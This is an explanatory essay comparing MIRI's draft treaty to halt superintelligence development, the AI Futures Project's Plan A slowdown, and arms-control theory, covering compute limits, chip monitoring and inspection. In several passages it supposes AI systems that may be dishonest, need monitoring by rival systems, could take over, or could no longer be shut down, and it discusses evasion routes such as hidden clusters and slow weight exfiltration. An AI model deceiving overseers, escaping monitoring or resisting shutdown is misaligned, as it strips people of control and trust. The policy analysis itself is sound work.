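The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has drafted a treaty to stop AI development before anyone builds superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles and a commentary on each. It starts from the view that AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. The halt would last until researchers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

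### Two founders, each with a veto

Article I forbids members to build superintelligence or to let anyone under their jurisdiction do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so members must presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Like the chemical weapons ban, the draft combines a broad prohibition with limits that inspectors can measure.

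Article III creates an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff who track chips and set technical rules. Scher and colleagues start with these two countries because neither could halt the race alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

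Other countries could join, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them. Amendments would also take effect once the council agreed. A different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-member council that decides mostly by majority. That council could order an inspection in China or the United States against that country's wishes, which would make both less likely to join. The November draft gives its council less authority over these two founders to make their membership more plausible.

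Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, needs a separate arrangement because many governments do not recognise it as a state. The draft would model this on Taiwan's existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement that includes the United States.

### The training limits

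Article IV sorts training runs by size. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s would need to reach each limit.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
| Above 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing | More than 18 days |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | More than half a year |
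| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than 5 years |

The draft rates an H100 at 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 16 of them perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second, so 10^22 operations take 18 days. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days for 10^22 and two years for 10^24, because they assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast.

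The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring because somebody with that many chips could reach the lowest limit in weeks but would need years to reach the prohibited level. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

A developer could try to cheat by linking several small clusters. Ten groups of 16 chips, working together without losing speed, would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months. The draft therefore treats chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. However, its definitions do not specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. A final treaty would have to settle this, because a developer could otherwise split one large run into many small ones.

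The draft's limits are far below current practice. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025. Developers seldom publish such figures for their newest systems, but Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the draft's limit. That limit is also strict compared with other proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set level. The three besides MIRI's set that level at 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27.

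Scher and colleagues, like Al Ramiah and colleagues, limit computation only because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They set the limit low because one that proved too high could be disastrous.

### What people could still do

The draft would stop frontier AI development but let companies keep running their existing models, so chatbot users would mainly notice that their chatbot had stopped improving. Developers could still build specialised systems for jobs such as diagnosing disease or driving cars, and the Technical Body could let some of these exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Owners would keep their chips, and members could buy new ones.

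Letting existing models run freely is riskier now than when MIRI wrote the draft. In August 2025, it was not obvious to Scher and colleagues that existing models could contribute much to creating superintelligence. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. A company could then obey every training limit while using its existing models to find ways around those limits. Scher and colleagues accept that AI able to automate much of AI research would require controls on use as well as training, and that controls on use would be more invasive.

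### Gathering the chips

Article V gives each country 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, place it in a declared site and send the Technical Body a register of the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are but would be monitored. Owners of small clusters would move their chips into supervised buildings and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Members would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

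The draft's own appendix expects the search to take much longer than 120 days.

| Clusters larger than | Registered by |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Day 10 |
| 100 | Day 100 |
| 16 | Year 2 |

Starting with the largest clusters makes sense because they hold most of the chips and could break the limits soonest. But a cluster of 99 chips that stayed hidden for two years could perform about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the prohibited amount. Small clusters would also be the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China.

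Under Article VI, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap annual production so that no country could stockpile chips before withdrawing from the agreement. Article VII requires continuous checks on what the chips are doing, using methods like those in the previous section. If the checks could not rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

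### Why a fixed limit weakens

Better algorithms would gradually weaken this limit, as they would any fixed FLOP limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. The table shows what would happen if that continued.

| Years after the treaty starts | A run of 10^24 FLOP would match an earlier run of | Limit needed to hold capability steady | Chips that could do the work of the original 16 |
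|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |

After three years, a single H100 could do more than the 16 chips could at the start, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself.

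The draft's safety margin may already be gone. Its limit was meant to be slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. If training efficiency triples each year, a run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would match a run of about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 used.

Progress may also have accelerated. In November 2026 OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of 13 models, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of these figures by the evaluation group METR, found that the loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year, about 7.1 times as fast.

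More computation also lowers the loss, so algorithms are not necessarily improving seven times faster. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a remark attributed to someone at METR that more efficient use of compute appears to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the rate should fall again. The speed of algorithmic improvement matters a great deal for the draft. At a threefold annual improvement, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match an earlier run of 10^26 after about four years, but at a tenfold improvement it would take only two.

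A low limit might slow the erosion. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Developers confined to 10^24 FLOP would get less from those methods, but a country that left the treaty with plenty of chips would get the full benefit immediately.

### Lowering the limit

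Article XIII lets the Technical Body test models trained within the limits, to learn how much developers can now achieve with a given amount of computation. If the results are alarming, the body's Director-General can lower a threshold immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so either the United States or China could restore the old limit by withholding approval. A ceiling that falls on a fixed schedule, the remedy suggested earlier for equal limits, would avoid this veto.

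Another approach is to limit the result of training instead of the compute used. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues for using perplexity, a measure equivalent to pretraining loss, in shared safety standards. Better algorithms would not weaken a limit on loss. But inspectors can calculate a run's FLOP before it starts, while they can only estimate its loss.

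A loss limit would also be easier to evade. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a developer could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning. MIRI's draft handles reinforcement learning better, because it counts it as training and sets a separate, lower limit for existing models.

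### Restricting research

The draft's main answer to better algorithms is to stop people from developing them. Article VIII restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to build
- ways to train large models outside monitored sites
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The Technical Body would classify each restricted project as either controlled, and allowed to continue under supervision, or banned. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned work. A scientist could still use AI to look for new drugs, for instance, as long as the project did not make AI in general more capable.

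Under Article IX, each country would create an agency to advise researchers on the rules and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted work, check where they were employed and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think these checks are feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. The checks would work best against large teams. Scher and colleagues concede that it would be hard to detect a few people pursuing an entirely different approach to AI on ordinary computers.

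The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produced it, even outside government. That law mainly controlled who could share the information. MIRI's draft would also stop people from seeking restricted knowledge about AI, a field whose methods are already widely known and whose products have many civilian uses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is much less restrictive, since it bans making nuclear weapons but not research in nuclear physics.

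### Inspections and force

Article X protects people who report violations. It cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them and requires members to offer them and their families asylum. It also lets members request challenge inspections. The inspected member would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, compared with up to five days under the chemical weapons treaty, and could receive at most 20 such inspections a year.

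The draft is much weaker than its model on one essential point, the approval of inspections. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council votes to stop it, but MIRI's version needs the agreement of both the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The other would still have its satellites, spies and informants, and would probably treat a refusal as evidence of cheating, but it would have to decide how to respond without having inspected the site.

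Article XII sets out how members may respond to an attempt to build superintelligence. They should normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail or there is no time, a member with credible evidence of such an attempt may sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the site. It must publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat has ended. Other members promise not to retaliate.

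Countries outside the treaty would be subject to the same measures. Members would normally refuse to sell these countries AI chips or the machines to make them, though companies from these countries could still rent monitored chips in member states. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, then surrender or disable its chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

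Most of these rules adapt an earlier one.

| Subject | Precedent | What the draft changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | A 1974 treaty capping underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons | Foreign inspectors must approve runs well below the cap |
| Chip register | START I's data on missile locations | Covers private property and moves some of it |
| Factory monitoring | INF Treaty inspectors at missile plants | Covers many stages of production |
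| Research limits | American law on atomic secrets | Forbids doing the research as well as sharing it |
| Use of force | Self-defence under the UN Charter | Names sabotage and military strikes in advance |
| Withdrawal | Notice periods of three months to a year | The country leaving must give up its equipment |

### The drafters' own doubts

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the agreement does not exist. They suggest reaching it in stages, starting with joint declarations and communication channels, then adding notices of large training runs, and only later binding limits. The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September 2026 would fit the early stages. But the history of hotlines shows that a channel does not lead to limits unless governments also negotiate them.

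Scher and colleagues are also unsure that the draft would keep working. It depends on dangerous AI needing many specialised chips, and a new method might not need them. Because the chips would remain in use, a country that broke the agreement might need little time to build superintelligence. Destroying the chips and the factories could lengthen that time to a decade or more, but people would lose AI services they already use. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and accept the shorter warning.

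### Could members stop a country that never joined?

A treaty cannot normally bind a country that has not accepted it. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but training a model is not an armed attack. Scher and colleagues argue in the draft that waiting for an attack would be useless, because a superintelligence could be unstoppable by then. They add that frightened governments would act anyway, and that written conditions might restrain them.

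The conditions would restrain the United States and China least. The council reviews each use of force, but it decides by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself. Force would also work poorly against a country with nuclear weapons. Russia could threaten to retaliate against an air strike, while a small state that imports its chips could hardly resist a joint American and Chinese embargo. The two founders would promise not to retaliate against each other, but that promise would be hard to believe after one had bombed the other's data centre. The draft mentions a less violent alternative, in which each country could permanently disable the other's chips remotely, but each country's armed forces would fear that the other side might do so in a crisis.

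### Civil liberties

The research rules would let governments watch scientists, question them and punish them for publishing an idea. In the United States this might be unconstitutional. The government went to court in 1979 to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such a ban violates free speech.

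Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could give one to ten people unrivalled power. They also suggest keeping official powers narrow and publishing how governments use them. The November draft is milder than *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would also monitor former AI researchers' whereabouts and restrict all research into AI methods beyond machine learning.

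The comparison with unchecked superintelligence is a good argument for accepting some restrictions, but it doesn't justify leaving out protections that would barely weaken the treaty. Only governments can start a dispute under Article XI. A researcher whose project the Technical Body had banned could ask it to reconsider, but the draft provides no independent court. The European Coal and Steel Community gave companies access to such a court in 1952.

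### A body that might never close

The agreement has no end date. It could end when AI safety research had a multi-year record of success and experts agreed on how to control superintelligence, but the draft leaves the exact conditions open. Because the council decides by consensus, either founder could keep the restrictions in force even after most of the world thought them unnecessary. Article VII also allows devices that would let the council disable chips remotely. If these devices became standard, the United States and China could together switch off much of any other member's AI.

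The body would be less powerful in one respect than the international laboratory that MAGIC proposes, since it would not train advanced models itself. Its emergency powers last 30 days, and the members meet every three years to review the treaty. These limits protect the founders more than anyone else, because a review conference cannot overrule the council.

An expiry date would help, but if the treaty lapsed unless both countries renewed it, either could end the halt by declining to renew, and might secretly prepare for that. A compromise would keep the ban in force but require a vote of the wider membership every few years to renew the council's powers over other countries. The two founders would then need to persuade the countries they regulate that the danger was still real.

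## A managed slowdown: Plan A of the AI Futures Project

MIRI's draft would halt frontier AI development until researchers can make superintelligence safe. *AI 2040*, which the American non-profit AI Futures Project released in July 2026, recommends slowing development instead. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would inspect each other's data centres while companies kept training better models. AI would reach about the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and stay there until around 2040, when work towards superintelligence would resume.

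The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, forecast how a race could end in disaster. Plan A describes what its six authors think should happen rather than what they expect. Scott Alexander, who rewrote some of its passages, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government makes only good choices in the story, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

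### From a deal in 2029 to a restart in 2040

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) goes through the AI Futures Project's text chapter by chapter. The table lists the main events. The length of the first halt comes from the project's supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*.

| Year | Events in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes an AI transparency law that changes little |
| 2028 | AI is the biggest issue in the US election |
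| 2029 | China accepts an American offer of a deal. Owners declare their chips, and new training stops for about six months |
| 2030 | Research restarts under shared principles |
| 2032 | Real GDP grows by about 50% in a year |
| 2034 | The world's AI chips equal 60 billion H100s |
| 2035 | AI matches top experts in every field, and governments pause further gains |
| 2038–39 | Researchers turn AI safety into a science and begin to trust AI systems |
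| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits, and progress towards superintelligence resumes |

Without the deal, AI in this scenario would fully automate AI research in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, expects this sooner, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with him, give his median estimate as the end of 2028. If he is right, a deal in 2029 could come too late.

Four principles govern the restart in 2030:

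- Buy time, by slowing down whenever regulators lack high confidence that the next step is safe.
- Make almost all AI research public, while keeping customers' use of AI private.
- Spread AI widely, so that dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
- Keep progress reversible, by relying on larger training runs more than on better algorithms.

The last principle is nearly the opposite of MIRI's low cap on training runs. The AI Futures Project reasons that governments can switch off a giant data centre but cannot withdraw an algorithm once people know it.

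### What the parties would have to do

The first requirement is to declare chips. Companies that had bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, would report first, along with chipmakers and other suppliers. Within a year, governments would account for the chips of every company that held more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Each country would send inspectors to the other's sites and install devices there to confirm that nobody was training new models.

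After the halt, companies could train only in *R&D data centres*, where American and Chinese auditors would record all activity. Other AI sites would be *inference data centres*, which could only run approved models. Companies would still own both kinds. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others watched, so there would be no world regulator. The two governments would set a common ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together.

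Anyone could read the code and the records of experiments, or buy time on the research chips. Model weights and some training data would stay secret. To stop thieves from copying the weights, the plan would limit all data leaving an R&D campus to about 1 megabyte a second and publish a copy of everything that left. A thief who used the whole connection could copy the trillion-number model from the section on verification in 23 days, and one who hid the copy in 1% of the traffic would need more than six years. Alexander writes that smuggling a model out over the network would take decades, which seems too optimistic for models of today's size.

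Finally, each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own chips before the other could take them. Plan A calls this *mutually assured compute destruction*.

### How much could stay hidden, and at what cost?

Summaries of the plan differ on how much compute inspectors would find. Alexander writes that they would find 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5% hidden. Hamamoto points out that in the scenario, each side is confident by the end of 2029 that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Sales records are enough to locate all but about 1% of chips, satellite images then reveal half of the remainder, and governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who hands over the rest.

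One per cent of the world's chips would still be about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, since the scenario's reporting threshold implies a world total of about 280 million. That is enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about a day. Plan A relies on legal projects to outgrow any secret one. By 2034 the same 2.8 million H100-equivalents would be less than 0.005% of the world's total. In a passage that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog, its authors put a secret project's chance of victory below 10%.

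Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Alexander thinks the technology could be ready in one to two years, soon enough for a deal in 2029. But Harack and colleagues (see the section on verification) expected the work to take five years of serious effort, which would last until late 2031. Amodo is still developing basic parts, including a way to wipe chips' memory. If these parts are late, governments would have to rely at first on inspectors with much more access.

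### The authors' odds

The authors compare Plan A with other choices an American government might make in 2029. Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, estimated the outcomes in the table, and five of the six estimated how likely each plan is to happen.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by AI | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
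| A: verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the lead for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through American regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but is confident in Plan A's advantage over the other plans in the table. The figures are informed guesses by people who also wrote the plan. Rodriguez and Cox give a higher chance of adoption, 5% to 20%, but their estimate covers Plan A "or something like it". According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has revised his estimate since publication.

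Even if governments adopted Plan A, Lifland's figures imply a 28% chance of an AI takeover. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. MIRI's drafters regard a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable, so they would reject Plan A even if they accepted these estimates.

### Why not stop completely?

The main argument against a complete halt is that treaties end. If a halt collapsed after ten years and safety research had made little progress, the race would resume from where it stopped. A long halt would also give cheats more time. The authors estimate that a project with the hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Eventually, better chips and algorithms might let a university train dangerous AI on its own computers.

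Plan A would therefore use the deal to build AI that can help with *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Billions of AI systems as capable as top human experts would work on it in guarded data centres, where systems from rival companies would monitor one another. These safeguards would matter most at first, because nobody could yet be sure the systems were honest.

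This plan also depends on a durable treaty, because a deal made in 2029 must last at least eleven years, with foreign auditors inside every frontier laboratory. New START, whose inspections were far less intrusive, worked as intended for nine years.

In a forum debate about the plan, one of the AI Futures Project's authors wrote that a complete halt "might even be better than Plan A". A critic favoured destroying the chip factories, which MIRI's drafters had decided against. The author agreed that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but replied that a secret project with 100,000 chips could give a country a real advantage if almost nobody else had any, whereas it would make little difference under Plan A.

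The choice also depends on whether stronger AI would help solve alignment. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that it would. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey by Mowshowitz, quotes his view that humans working on alignment with AI's help are likely to reach wrong answers. But Soares thinks attempting Plan A could produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a halt. The switch would be easier early, before economies came to depend on the new systems.

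### What would end the pause

The pause that begins in 2035 has no fixed end. In the scenario, regulators lift it after researchers have learned to check whether an AI system can be trusted, which takes until about 2040. Rodriguez and Cox say the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, and Alexander would accept waiting until 2100. Because the two governments raise the ceiling together, either could presumably prolong the pause by refusing to raise it.

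The restart would be much harder to undo than the pause. By 2040, people in the scenario have handed so much to AI that they could no longer shut it down if they wanted to. A mistake in judging whether the AI systems are aligned would then be permanent, and that judgement would rely partly on research done by the same systems.

### Why would either government stay in?

Governments can use inspections to check whether a rival is complying, but inspections do not make compliance worthwhile. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Plan A attracts China by offering it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions the United States is least likely to make. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, China would see the deal as containment.

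*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the present course is terrible for China and that China will realise this as American AI improves, which would give it a reason to sign a deal. Stafford and Trager's model of knowledge-sharing suggests that the United States might keep to the deal after signing, but only if its lead was not too large. A reader on the project's blog adds that slowing America could be a goal in itself for China, which could sign the deal and run a secret project even if that project had little chance of winning.

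Compute destruction is meant to punish a country that breaks the deal, but both sides would first have to agree that a breach had occurred. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that nuclear deterrence relies on radar that can detect a missile launch. The evidence of a forbidden advance in AI might be a test result that experts dispute for months, and few presidents would give up data centres worth trillions of dollars over such a result.

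If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the new chips, the situation would be more dangerous than if there had been no deal. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, compares the build-up of compute to filling a city with dry wood while a fire waits at the gates. In the scenario, the world's compute grows more than 200-fold between 2029 and 2034. Kokotajlo accepts that a renewed race would go much faster with ten or a hundred times the compute, which is why the plan includes destroying the chips. The plan therefore has no good answer to Davidson's objection unless its deterrent works.

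### Would open research help secret projects?

Publishing research would also give secret projects better methods. Plan A considers two less open arrangements and gives estimates, which it describes as very rough, of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Arrangement | Share that leaks |
|---|---|
| Nearly all research is public | 67% |
| Researchers and auditors work inside a guarded site, and the public gets edited reports | 47% |
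| Staff may not leave the site or send out information | 14% |

The AI Futures Project still prefers openness, because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. Officials who cannot share a company's secrets with outsiders have to rely on that company's experts. Public evidence would let academics and rivals find mistakes. Openness would also weaken the motive to race. For example, many researchers value being able to read a model's written reasoning. A company might give that up to build a stronger model, but it would gain little if its competitors could copy the method immediately.

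The authors' main defence against leaks is to keep companies from discovering new algorithms in the first place. According to a participant in the forum debate, Romeo Dean, another of the six authors, has conceded that regulators would have to do most of this. Another participant imagined an Indian company publishing a slightly better training method, and an American agency with 200 staff taking months to notice the danger, by which time everyone would have copied it. He doubted that such regulation could slow progress more than twofold. This is a serious weakness, because regulators have no way to measure ideas that is comparable to counting chips.

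*Total research transparency would be nice* calls openness the "beating heart" of Plan A. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, says the plan could work with less openness. A more closed version would be easier for companies to accept but would lose some of the public scrutiny that the authors consider the main benefit.

### Government power and a first step

Séb Krier of Google DeepMind fears that the monitoring would give governments tools for repression. The authors reply that the US government can already look inside data centres and block a model's release, and that openness would let the public watch the officials. This reply is more persuasive for the United States than for China, where Krier doubts that the public would see what regulators were doing. He also complains that the plan does not say what would happen to Taiwan, and the authors do not answer that question in their reply.

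Much of the opposition comes from people who do not expect superintelligence soon, and so think the plan would bring very little benefit in return for its drawbacks. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure who is right. He suggests that both sides agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%.

Kokotajlo, who testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress. The United States could start without a treaty. But if China never matched the rules, the result would resemble Plan C+, which Lifland gives a 45% chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

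## When rivals agree, and whether AI meets the conditions

MIRI's halt and Plan A both require the United States and China to admit each other's inspectors to their data centres. Rivals have seldom accepted anything so intrusive, even when an arms race was doing serious harm to both sides. Political scientists have tried to explain why, and their explanations suggest which limits on AI two hostile governments might accept.

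### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find that fear of secret cheating, a common explanation, does not fully account for the rarity of agreements, because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect everything. But such inspections would also reveal other things, such as where a base is weak. Inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that the rival would do better to attack or rearm. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency-security trade-off*.

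Suppose a state will refrain from secret arming only if inspectors have at least a 60% chance of catching it. Keeping the deal is worth 10 points to its rival, and attacking the state while knowing little about it is worth 5. If each increase of 10 percentage points in the chance of detection also reveals secrets that make an attack worth 1 point more, the rival will prefer to attack once that chance passes 50%. No level of inspection then satisfies both sides. If better-designed inspections revealed half as much, an attack would be worth only 8 points at a 60% chance of detection, and a deal would be possible.

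In the model, rivals could always make a deal if inspections revealed no other secrets, no matter how quickly a cheater could arm. A state that detected cheating immediately would be no worse off than if it had never signed.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races. The first is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States took this as a sign of guilt. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while it was helping his opponents. In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime.

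Between the world wars, governments limited battleships without inspections, because shipyards built them in the open over several years. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen, and that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to protect it. The United States did not want Japan to learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

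The Cold War case shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then realised it could not accept the same inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead provided for a sensor at one factory gate, which could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

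These cases are good evidence that governments worry about the trade-off, but weaker evidence that it decided the outcome. Saddam meant to restart his programmes once sanctions ended, and from 1998 American law supported removing him, so fuller inspections might not have prevented the war. Soviet leaders accepted inspections partly because they concluded that their generals were hiding waste more than military secrets. A leader who wants a deal may judge inspections less risky. The three races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how far the trade-off was to blame.

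### Telling military from civilian uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to identify which technologies suffer most from this problem. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. Inspectors need more access when it is low. *Integration* is how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. The same access exposes more secrets when integration is high. The table gives an example of each combination.

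| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Missiles in silos: satellites can count them | Warships: observers can recognise them |
| Hard to tell apart | Uranium enrichment: inspectors must go inside, but learn little about the army | Cyber tools: inspectors must see almost everything |

Vaynman and Volpe's evidence is a comparison of all the major weapon technologies available to states over the past 150 years. Such a comparison can reveal a pattern, but a technology's category can change. In the 1930s governments could not tell how quickly a civilian aircraft factory might switch to making bombers, yet Vaynman and Volpe now count aircraft among the technologies whose military and civilian uses are easy to distinguish. Political choices can also separate the two uses. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same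 way, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos while the space rockets stayed above ground.

In a 2025 chapter for Perry World House, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control. Software that plans deliveries can also coordinate a swarm of armed drones. To tell the two uses apart, inspectors might need to see the code, the training data and the plans for using the system, which would expose both commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider an IAEA for AI "fundamentally flawed" as a way to control general-purpose models.

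### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, but treats a project to build superintelligence as an exception. Such a project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. No economy would yet depend on superintelligence, so inspectors would find few unrelated secrets at the site, especially if the armed forces ran their own AI elsewhere. The paper concedes that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far fewer chips.

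Size separates frontier training from most other computing, but not from the training of the next commercial model, which may use the same building and methods. Vaynman and Volpe are therefore right that inspectors could not easily judge a project's purpose. A treaty could avoid having to judge purpose by limiting every large training run, as MIRI's draft does, but the sacrifice will grow as more businesses rely on each new model.

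The paper also explains why rivals might want such a treaty. People who favour racing assume that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other state. If so, a rival would have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Losing control of the system would be catastrophic, and whoever ran it could also overpower their own country's government. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because rivals who could steal the research would keep pace and those who could not might attack.

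In the paper's example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each should then hold back if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will, so verification could be far from perfect. But the paper also treats being at a rival's mercy as a worst case, and a payoff of 0, only 1 point below that of a joint race, hardly reflects this. If the payoff for holding back alone were −10, each country would have to be 58% sure.

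### A pause that gets harder to keep

Even a verifiable pause may not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's discoveries, a process called *diffusion*. If the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap narrows, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

If diffusion closes a constant share δ of the remaining gap each month and the follower makes constant monthly progress a of its own, the follower closes an initial gap G in ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months. For example, if the gap is 100 points, diffusion closes 10% of it a month and the follower adds 2 points of its own, the follower starts by gaining 12 points a month. At that pace it would catch up in about eight months, but it takes about 18 because diffusion adds fewer points as the gap shrinks.

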